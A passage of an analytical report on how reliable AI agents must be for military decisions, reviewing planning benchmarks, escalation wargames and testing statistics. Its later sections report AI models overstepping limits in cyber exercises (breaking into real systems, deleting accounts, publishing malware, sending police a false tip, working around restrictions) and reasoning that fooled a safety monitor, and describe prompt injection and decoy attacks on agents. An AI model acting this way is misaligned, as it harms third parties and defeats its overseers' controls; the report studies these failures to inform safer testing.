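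An agent that obeys the laws of war may still not be reliable enough for a commander. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that US forces in Afghanistan complied with the laws of war and still caused more civilian casualties than they wanted to. A government could reasonably set a stricter limit for agents than the law does.

Reliability figures still matter in law. An agent that hits the wrong building half the time would make it very hard to meet the duty to verify targets. If an agent became much better than people at recognising civilians, using it to check targets might count as a feasible precaution. The implications of accuracy for proportionality are less clear, because there is no agreed way to weigh the military value of destroying a bridge against the harm to people living next to it.

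*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that some agents are unacceptable in lethal operations however accurate they are. Its main example is an agent that merges battlefield data. The agent decides which sensors to consult, which conflicting reports to accept and when it has enough evidence. By the time an officer sees a recommended target, the agent has already made many of the judgements that matter. Davidovic considers such agents incompatible with international proposals on military AI, which require human judgement and control.

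If this is right, no level of reliability would be enough for those uses. But the proposals Davidovic relies on aren't binding law, and staff officers already filter what a commander sees. A commander might also exercise judgement in advance, by limiting where an agent may operate and what it may strike. This argument is more convincing for an empty stretch of sea than for a city, where the number of civilians on a street can change within minutes.

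The screening move isn't an attack, so the rules on attacks mostly don't cover it. The protocol still requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which lawyers usually take to include troop movements. An army would therefore have more legal freedom to delegate movements than strikes, even when a bad movement could lead to more deaths.

### Grading decisions

Four features of a decision affect how reliable an agent should be. The cost rule already covers two of them, since greater harm raises the loss per error and time pressure raises the officers' own error rate. It leaves out whether anyone can reverse a mistake and how quickly a mistake becomes visible. If an agent directing supply trucks turns out to be worse than its tests suggested, the army will soon notice that the trucks are late and can take the job back. If the agent directs screening units, the army might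 find out only after losing a battle.

One way to allow for this is to divide the break-even rate, h + B/L, by a safety margin. The table uses a margin of 1 if mistakes are both reversible and quickly visible, 3 if only one of these is true, and 10 if neither is. The benefit of delegating is 0.5 throughout.

The missile figure covers only failures to stop a missile, and firing at a friendly aircraft would need its own, much lower limit. For strikes near civilians, a 0.1% limit would still allow 13 wrong strikes in a campaign against 13,000 targets. Officers with the assumed 1% error rate would carry out 130. A government that would accept only one wrong strike would have to set the limit at about 0.008%. It is harder to prove that an agent meets a lower limit, and even 0.1% would take thousands of trials.

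This report's limits on serious errors are illustrative. They are based on assumed losses, human error rates and margins, and no armed force has adopted them.

| Decision | Loss per error | Officers' error rate | Break-even rate | Margin | Limit for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedule supply trucks on safe roads | 10 | 2% | 7% | 1 | 7% |
| Move a maintenance unit | 50 | 2% | 3% | 3 | 1% |
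| Stop an incoming missile | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 3 | 20% |
| Move a screening unit before an attack | 1,000 | 2% | 2.05% | 10 | 0.2% |
| Choose and strike a target near civilians | 10,000 | 1% | 1.005% | 10 | 0.1%, if the law allows delegation at all |

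## How well do AI systems perform on military decision tasks?

In a US Air Force experiment whose conditions favoured AI tools, the tools drafted workable attack plans faster and more often than military staff did. On the wider job of working out what a mission requires, the best models still miss much of what expert planners look for. None of the main published experiments had an agent direct forces through a whole operation and compared the outcome with that of an experienced staff.

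### Writing courses of action

The Air Force compares people and machines in a series of events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies bring planning software to Las Vegas and develop it with the people who would use it. The first event, in April 2025, was for building prototypes, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

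In DASH 2, held that August, staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. That is about 320 seconds per human plan and 0.8 seconds per AI plan, which matches the 400-fold difference that Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

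Not all of the machine plans would have worked. Joint Base San Antonio describes one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%. Developers could fix some faults easily, but only after people had found them. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes that the general who presented the results described them more cautiously than the press release did.

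The speed advantage also shrinks if someone has to check the plans. An officer who spends two minutes on each of ten machine-generated plans needs 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three of their own.

The most widely quoted result comes from DASH 3, an experiment held in September 2025. Tools from six companies competed with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48% of these viable and tactically valid. The best tool scored 97%, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools took under a minute.

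Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally use.

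Both sides received the same background material of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could read them. In a real operation, somebody would have to keep reformatting and rewriting as new reports arrived.

The result is still informative, because wars also put tired people in front of unfamiliar problems. Ohlund said that participants forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained. But 48% is a poor estimate of how often an experienced staff produces a workable plan in its own field. It also implies an error rate far above the 2% assumed for officers in the earlier examples, partly because a draft plan normally goes through several more people before anyone acts on it.

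The 97% is uncertain too, because it is the best of six results and Breaking Defense does not report how many plans the tools wrote. If each tool wrote 30 plans and had a true success rate of 90%, the best of the six would still score about 96% on average, through luck alone. The Air Force would have to test the winning tool again on new problems to estimate its true success rate.

A staff also doesn't need every draft to work. If it writes three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. For a commander who can recognise a viable plan, the disadvantage is therefore much smaller than the gap between 48% and 97% suggests. Under full delegation, the agent has to choose among its own plans, and DASH 3's viability figures don't measure how well it would do that.

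Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If a tool did each step acceptably 97% of the time and errors were independent, it would complete all 13 acceptably 67% of the time. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use and none could replace human planners by itself.

The Air Force held another DASH experiment in September 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers workload and a faster way of buying software, but does not report what share of the plans were viable. The best public figure for that share is therefore still 97%, although it describes tools that are more than a year old.

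Academic work on this task is at an earlier stage. COA-GPT, a 2024 system by Goecks and Waytowich, used a general-purpose language model to draft courses of action faster. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites the speed of such systems as a sign that language models may become important in wargaming and decision support. Speed alone is little evidence that a commander should follow the plans these systems produce.

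### Understanding the mission

Before writing courses of action, a staff carries out mission analysis. It reads the orders, the intelligence and the commander's guidance, then sets out the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and open questions. In the screening case, the staff would establish at this stage that the attack depends on the screen. If it leaves that out, a later planner may think the screening unit is free.

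The most favourable result comes from Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the US company Scale AI supplies the programme with software meant to automate staff work, help draft plans and wargame the alternatives. Planning teams that used AI agents reportedly finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

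Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) attributes this figure to "independent testing by a leading defense research organization", which it doesn't name. The same item promotes an eBook from Scale AI. The figure also appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sign-up page on Defense One's website marked as sponsored by the company. The testing organisation's report does not appear to be public.

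Without that report, outsiders can't tell how many teams took part, who judged the quality, or whether the judges knew which teams had used AI. The 36% is also slightly ambiguous. The company's wording suggests that the teams took 36% less time, which would cut a ten-hour job to 6.4 hours, but it could mean that they worked at 1.36 times the normal rate, which would cut it to 7.4 hours.

The claim is plausible, because much of mission analysis is reading and summarising. But it is evidence about people working with agents, so it doesn't show what the agents would have produced alone. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) describes agents as already proven in US pilot projects but leaves the operational evidence to later papers. It also recommends that people keep approving operational tasking in the near term.

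An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College compared a traditional staff with one that used agents built on Palantir's Vantage software. Small Wars Journal reports that the staff using agents was more efficient and produced good written work, but that the agents needed human oversight. Each approach was tested with only one staff, so a difference in results could be due to the people as much as the software.

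*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests what language models can do without a staff. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents. The packets contain unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures, as real ones do. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another AI model graded them against the requirements.

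The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. It scored 0.57 on the main measure, which also accounts for importance. A brief earns nine points for each critical finding, five for each important one and two for each useful detail, and loses five or nine for each listed mistake. The score is the total divided by the points available for all the required findings. For example, if a scenario had ten required findings, all critical, a brief that included seven of them and made one critical mistake would score (63 − 9)/90, or 0.60.

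Models did worse as the task required more judgement:

| What the requirement calls for | Share met, all models |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion drawn from several facts | 49% |
| A planning judgement that no document states | 33% |

The AI systems were also better at describing the situation than at anticipating what the commander would have to decide. They met 72% of the requirements about limits on the operation, but only 31% of those about the information the commander would need.

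In one scenario, US forces protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare for a possible change of regime. The two efforts have to stay separate, or the protection mission will look like a pretext for invasion. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for the release of evidence of killings. The approach was meant to weaken the regime by protecting civilians, but the brief never explained how that would work. It also replaced a list of seven partner governments with "willing regional partners", which doesn't tell a planner which governments to contact.

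At least 60% of the missed requirements were omissions of this kind, while fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. An officer who checks each sentence of such a brief may find nothing wrong with it. With decision support, the officer can therefore catch these failures only by knowing the situation well enough to notice what is missing, and full delegation removes that check.

The models made about four errors of commission per brief. In the step that lists known facts, they fell into 44% of the traps, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

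Refusals were a separate problem. A content filter blocked every brief Claude Fable 5.1 attempted in one scenario and four of five in another. An army can work around a filter it knows about, but before an operation it would need to find out what triggers the filter.

It is hard to say how far these scores are from competence, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have a human staff write briefs for comparison. Each would take a planning team a week or more. The word limit also leaves fewer than 30 words for each required finding, so even a good staff might miss many of them. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08.

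Four trained planners graded 190 of the same judgements as the AI grader, which agreed with the majority in 78% of the cases where there was one. This reduces the concern about the grading. The planners split two against two on 26 items, which suggests that any such test is limited because experts don't fully share a standard.

Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which benefits if military customers think models are useful, but also if plain models look inadequate next to the systems it builds around them. The company has released the packets, briefs and grades, so others can check the work.

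Better models seem to help, as GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 more than GPT-5.4. If each further generation brought the same gain, the leading score would pass 0.9 after three generations, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. Giving the same model more time to reason changed scores by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them. Each model received the whole packet in a single prompt, so an agent that could reread documents and check its own draft might do better.

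### Advising states in a crisis

In another group of studies, language models make or recommend decisions for governments. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two influential ones from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the framing of the scenario.

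An earlier version of the second study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), emphasised the considerable overlap between the two sets of answers. Both findings can hold, because a model can agree with experts on most choices and still differ on the few that lead to war. The models in these studies are several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a list of things to test.

CSIS and Scale AI built a larger test, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). It now covers eight models and 66,473 data points, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while versions of Claude and GPT chose to reduce the conflict.

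All eight models recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. A headquarters would want to know this before asking a model for options. The large sample makes the averages fairly precise for these models, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may not share these biases.

Payne ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

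The models escalated far more than historical leaders have. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The rules may partly explain this, because every game ended with a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to compromise.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as the model's own choice. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, which the accident then escalated.

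For military use, the effect of deadlines may matter more than the average level of violence. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) on a 1,000-point scale. Opponents that had predicted restraint from its earlier moves were unprepared for the escalation.

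An officer who had watched an agent reassign units sensibly through weeks of quiet exercises could make the same mistake and expect it to do as well an hour before an attack. The evidence for a deadline effect is only suggestive. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain the difference. GPT-5.2 also played only 12 games against other models. If deadlines made no difference, its wins would still split at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6% of the time.

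It is hard to judge consistency from these games, because each pair of models played its six games across different scenarios, so a change in behaviour could come from the scenario or from chance. Payne reports that Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time and Gemini 50% of the time, but this measures bluffing more than unreliability. *MA-Bench* is a better starting point for measuring consistency because each model wrote at least three briefs per scenario, though the published scores are averages across those briefs.

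### Do the games predict behaviour in the field?

A wargame lacks the fear and responsibility that human players would feel in a real war. A language model receives text in both cases, so the difference could be smaller for a model. A model that reacts badly to a deadline in a game might also do so in a real headquarters.

However, an agent in an operation would be given quite different text. A game that casts a model as the leader of a declining power and offers it a menu of nuclear options invites dramatic play. An agent that manages units would have a narrower role, a set of tools and standing limits on its actions, and it would follow the commander's intent instead of choosing the war's aims. The model might also recognise the game as fiction and respond to it as a story. The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would break their limits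 in an operation.

The games are more useful for finding possible failures than for estimating how common they are. Testers should vary the deadline if GPT-5.2 can change its behaviour sharply when time is short, and swap the countries if advice depends on which one asks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to an operational concern because it examines whether models acting for nations respect the law on targeting and how much civilian harm they tolerate.

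NATO is also examining how models behave across a whole exercise. Its Joint Warfare Centre held its first AI-enabled wargame in November 2025 to find out whether people and AI could work together in such games, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

### What would count as competence?

Few of these studies measure what happens when forces carry out a plan. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) describes a German research project that does this in simulation, with fleets of uncrewed vessels fighting each other over about 5,000 runs. Tactics from large language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. A language model that writes convincing plans may therefore still produce weak tactics, and an army might get better results by having it call on specialised software. The project compared AI systems only with each other, so it doesn't show how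 either kind of agent would compare with officers.

| Experiment | Size | Compared with | What it measured | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 3 | Number of plans not given | Military personnel outside their usual field | Speed and share judged viable | US Air Force |
| Thunderforge test | Not given | Teams without the agents | Speed and judged quality | Unnamed organisation; publicised by Scale AI |
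| Staff college experiment | Two staffs | A traditional staff | Efficiency and judged quality | US Army staff college |
| *MA-Bench* | 1,020 briefs | Experts' list of requirements | Share of requirements met | Mostly Scale AI |
| CSIS benchmark | 66,473 data points | Other models | How escalatory the advice was | CSIS and Scale AI |
| Nuclear crisis games | 21 games | Other models | Escalation and wins in the game | Payne |
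| German fleet simulation | About 5,000 runs | Specialised AI agents | Wins in simulation | German research project |

Expert judgement is a reasonable way to reject an impossible plan, but it is less reliable for choosing between two plausible ones, because the better plan depends on how the enemy responds. The strongest human comparison in the table also has the least information about how it was done.

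An inexpensive next step would be to have experienced staffs write briefs for the *MA-Bench* scenarios, then grade them mixed in with the models' briefs. If the staffs also scored around 60%, the models' apparent shortfall would mostly reflect a demanding list of requirements. If the staffs scored 90%, the models would be well behind them on the first stage of planning.

Showing mission-level competence would require a longer trial, in which an agent commands simulated units for several days against human opponents and has to deal with the consequences of its earlier orders. An experienced staff working alone and a staff advised by the agent would face the same scenarios, with the same information and time. The scenarios would have to be new to the developer and include missing reports, changed orders and sudden deadlines.

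Tests would need to show that the agent alone makes serious errors no more often than the staff does with the agent's advice, and that the same is true of the very worst errors. This result would have to hold across many scenarios and repeated runs of each. Winning more battles would not be enough, since a side can also win by luck.

A simulator could also restart a battle from the moment the agent moved the screening unit and replay it many times with the unit left in place. Comparing the outcomes would give an estimate of how much harm the move did, which no real battle can provide. None of the experiments in the table reports such a comparison for a mission-level decision.

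## What happens to reliability against an enemy and outside the test?

An unchanged AI agent can become much less reliable in new conditions. A reliability figure such as 95% is an average over the situations in a test, so it holds outside the test only if similar situations come up about as often. War brings new situations, and an enemy tries to create the ones that the agent handles worst. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, in some cases after concluding that the real internet was a simulation.

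### New conditions

Suppose an agent reassigns units acceptably in 98% of exercises with working data links and in 60% of those with jammed links. If a tenth of the exercises involve jamming, its overall reliability is about 94%. In a war where jamming affects half of its decisions, its reliability falls to 79%, and bad decisions are more than three times as common as in the exercises.

Testers could predict that fall if they had recorded the two results separately, but not how the agent would do in conditions they had never tried. Maven's reported accuracy at recognising tanks halved in snow, according to the 2024 figures cited earlier. The best tool in DASH 3 read only reformatted files, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle raw reports.

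Agents may adapt to change better than older software. Davidovic gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph while a camera measures it at 38. Older software needs a rule for each pair of sensors, or it may record two vehicles. An agent could infer that both sensors are probably seeing the same vehicle from different angles and with different delays. This is plausible, but Davidovic offers no measurements. Rabanser and colleagues made the models' tools fail at random, and most models coped well, but an attack may knock out several sources at once.

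Even a small change, such as when a model receives a reminder, can affect whether it stays within its limits. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity tests that had gone wrong covered a run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked systems outside the exercise. Researchers replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came in between.

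Few testers would consider three extra steps a new condition, but an agent in a headquarters might read twenty reports between a commander's instruction to keep the screen in place and the decision it applies to. A test that checks obedience right after the instruction would make the agent look more dependable than it is.

Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory also changes as it works, so it is a different test subject from one week to the next even if nobody updates it. For example, it might learn to trust a certain sensor in open country, then rely on that sensor too much in a city.

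### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Most tests sample situations without searching for the worst one. Suppose an agent falls for 1% of possible deceptions. A test on a random sample of them would put its reliability at about 99%. An enemy who can try independent deceptions in private has a 95% chance of finding one that works within 300 attempts, and can then use it repeatedly. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, the enemy needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which may not be hard if software can generate them.

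The enemy wouldn't normally have the army's own agent to practise on, but practising on a commercial model could still be useful. Armed forces buy models from companies that also sell to the public, and although a trick that fools one model may not fool another, different models share many of their errors.

Decoys are the oldest form of such deception. In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 objects, the agent flagged 99 real targets and 99 false ones, for a precision of 50%. If the enemy adds 300 decoys and half of them fool the agent, precision drops to 28%. The agent still finds 99% of the real targets, so a test that measured only detection would not reveal the drop in precision.

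Combining sensors doesn't always help. In another of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks an agent to work out which truck is carrying a hostage. The agent picks one because three cameras have detected a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. An enemy could hang blue cloth in a different truck. All three cameras would detect it correctly, and the matching detections would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

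Jamming can also steer an agent toward a source the enemy has chosen. Davidovic notes that an agent can switch to another sensor when one becomes unreliable, which is usually an advantage. But an enemy who jams four of an agent's five sources can predict that it will turn to the fifth, and can prepare false reports there.

Agents built on language models have a further weakness, because they receive both their instructions and their evidence as text. A sentence in a captured document or on a web page can therefore influence an agent as if it were an order, a problem researchers call prompt injection. A human analyst would be unlikely to obey a note in an enemy's files that said "ignore your commander", but a model has no completely dependable way to tell instructions from evidence.

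The risk grows when an agent selects its own sources. An army can inspect ten fixed data feeds and control who writes to them, but it can't do this for everything an agent might decide to read. An enemy needs to corrupt only one source that the agent will consult. If the agent then stores false information from that source in its memory, it could affect decisions for weeks.

Anthropic's assessment includes measurements of how much the text an agent reads can change its actions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. When researchers replayed the run unchanged, the model acted against the company's site 69% of the time. When they added a notice to the site's output saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. A stronger note, placed where a user's instructions would appear, cut the rate to zero.

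In that case the text made the agent behave better. But an enemy could put a similar notice on a military system, or label a headquarters as a hospital, to stop an agent from acting against it. An agent that ignored all such notices would be dangerous too, because some of them are true. Agents have to check these notices against a source the enemy can't write to.

The text had less effect on what Mythos 5 did. When the model was about to commit to its attack, signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the system was real from about 11% to 88%. It still went on acting outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs, so changing an agent's stated view of its situation doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

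These figures come from researchers who were trying to explain past behaviour, so they don't show how often a determined enemy would succeed. An enemy who could refine the wording over thousands of attempts would probably succeed more often than the researchers did.

### Mistaking reality for an exercise

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which its models entered real systems without permission. Each model was in a capture-the-flag exercise, a test that requires breaking into a practice system and retrieving secret data. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

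| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Part of the exercise | Broke into an outside machine and read personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
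| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Broke into outside accounts | It recognised that the target was real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because researchers asked only the copies directly. But the original often discussed the question anyway, and described 72% of the results as part of a simulation.

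It also explained away contrary evidence. Fifteen outside computers installed its malicious software, probably because security companies were checking new software for threats. The model treated these companies as scripted characters. At one point it wrote that uploading the software to the real internet would be unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

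Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. It raised the issue unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. Requiring an agent to state who authorised a serious action before taking it might therefore catch some errors. This check would be less useful with a model like Mythos 5, which changed course in only 7% of cases when researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk of harm.

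Such behaviour would have looked negligible in an average over all tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation, in which the task had no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time.

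The same confusion would be dangerous in a command system, because a headquarters may rehearse an operation on the same software it later uses to run the real one. An agent that mistook a real operation for a rehearsal might release the screening unit to see how the enemy responded. If it mistook a rehearsal for a real operation, it might send live orders against a simulated attack, and a neighbouring country would see real troops moving. An enemy could also try to cause this confusion by planting signs that an operation is only an exercise.

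It also makes good test results harder to interpret. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results can't show whether they would have avoided such actions in a real setting.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives some reason for doubt. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

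Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even when, if asked, it said the attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has said it is in a simulation.

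### Working around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents from its evaluations and internal use. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of them involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task as given. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists examples such as reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. It selected them because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it should.

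Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while making up practice tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A commander's list of prohibitions could easily have similar gaps.

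A persistent agent could also get past the program suggested earlier, which blocks any order to move a screening unit before its replacement arrives. The agent might mark the replacement as arrived or relabel the screening unit. This is another reason to give the program its own position data, which the agent can't edit.

Some agents do try to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A fault in the test software kept it from quitting, and it tried to quit seven more times during the run. It broke into the outside machine only after its first attempt to quit failed. An agent that refers doubtful cases to an officer needs a safe default, such as leaving units where they are, for when jamming prevents the officer from answering.

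### Explanations and remedies

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. It now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Evaluators of a military trial would face the same difficulty, because an agent's written reasoning may not show why it really gave an order.

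Anthropic has not found a single root cause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it suspected training tasks that a model could pass only, or more easily, by cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and that model broke out of simulated test environments and attacked other simulated systems. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't prove that it did so in Mythos 5. The September assessment found that biased reasoning hadn't increased during training.

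Anthropic also notes that the models had been told to attack something and were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is less reassuring for armed forces, which might want agents for that kind of work. Anthropic found no sign that the models were hiding their actions or pursuing goals of their own.

OpenAI's containment failed for a different reason. Its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so correct configuration alone would not have stopped them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says the two companies' disclosures raise new questions about how AI developers secure their tests.

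Anthropic's remedies include stronger isolation, changes to training, and monitors that block a suspicious action before it happens and alert a person. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to state which systems are off limits. It also recommends telling a model that it "should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't, because a false claim can make the model doubt other evidence. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations by the time of the October disclosures.

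Anthropic tested its defences on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The safeguards that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and another set, used in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to establish a success rate, since a defence that works only 40% of the time would still block all three about 6% of the time. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. If an enemy misleads an agent, the same deception might also mislead an AI system that checks the agent's reasoning.

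Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. An army can isolate an agent during exercises, but in an operation, an agent that commands units has to be able to send them orders. The army could limit which units the agent can reach and which orders it can send, but the agent's mistakes within those limits would affect real forces.

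## How could anyone show that an agent is reliable enough?

A few dozen successful trials could show that an agent is good enough to reschedule supply trucks. Testers would need about 1,500 realistic trials without a serious error to trust it to move a screening unit before an attack, and the result would hold only for that version of the agent in similar conditions. No feasible number of trials could show that the rarest disasters are unlikely enough.

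### How many trials?

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a serious error. If its true reliability were R, the chance of this happening would be Rⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the agent is at least as reliable as R need that chance to be no more than 5%, so:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. A good shortcut is to divide three by the error rate they want to rule out.

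If the agent fails once, testers have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. The condition becomes Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and meeting it takes 58% more trials than with no failures.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

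Testers have to decide before the test starts how many errors they will allow. If they extend the test each time the agent fails, a bad agent has more than a 5% chance of eventually passing.

Under the illustrative limits given earlier, the supply truck agent would need 42 error-free trials and the screening agent 1,497. If each screening trial took a full day's exercise, one team would need four years to run them all. To have a good chance of passing, the agent would have to err much less often than its limit allows. An agent that erred in 0.1% of decisions, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time.

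Comparing the agent with officers takes even more trials. If officers err 2% of the time and the agent 1%, testers need about 1,800 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better.

All these figures assume independent trials. An exercise might produce 100 decisions, but they share the same weather, enemy and faulty reports. If the errors in any two decisions from the same exercise have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 decisions from 30 exercises provide only as much evidence as about 275 independent ones (3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)), which is too few to show even 99% reliability.

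### Failures too rare to test for

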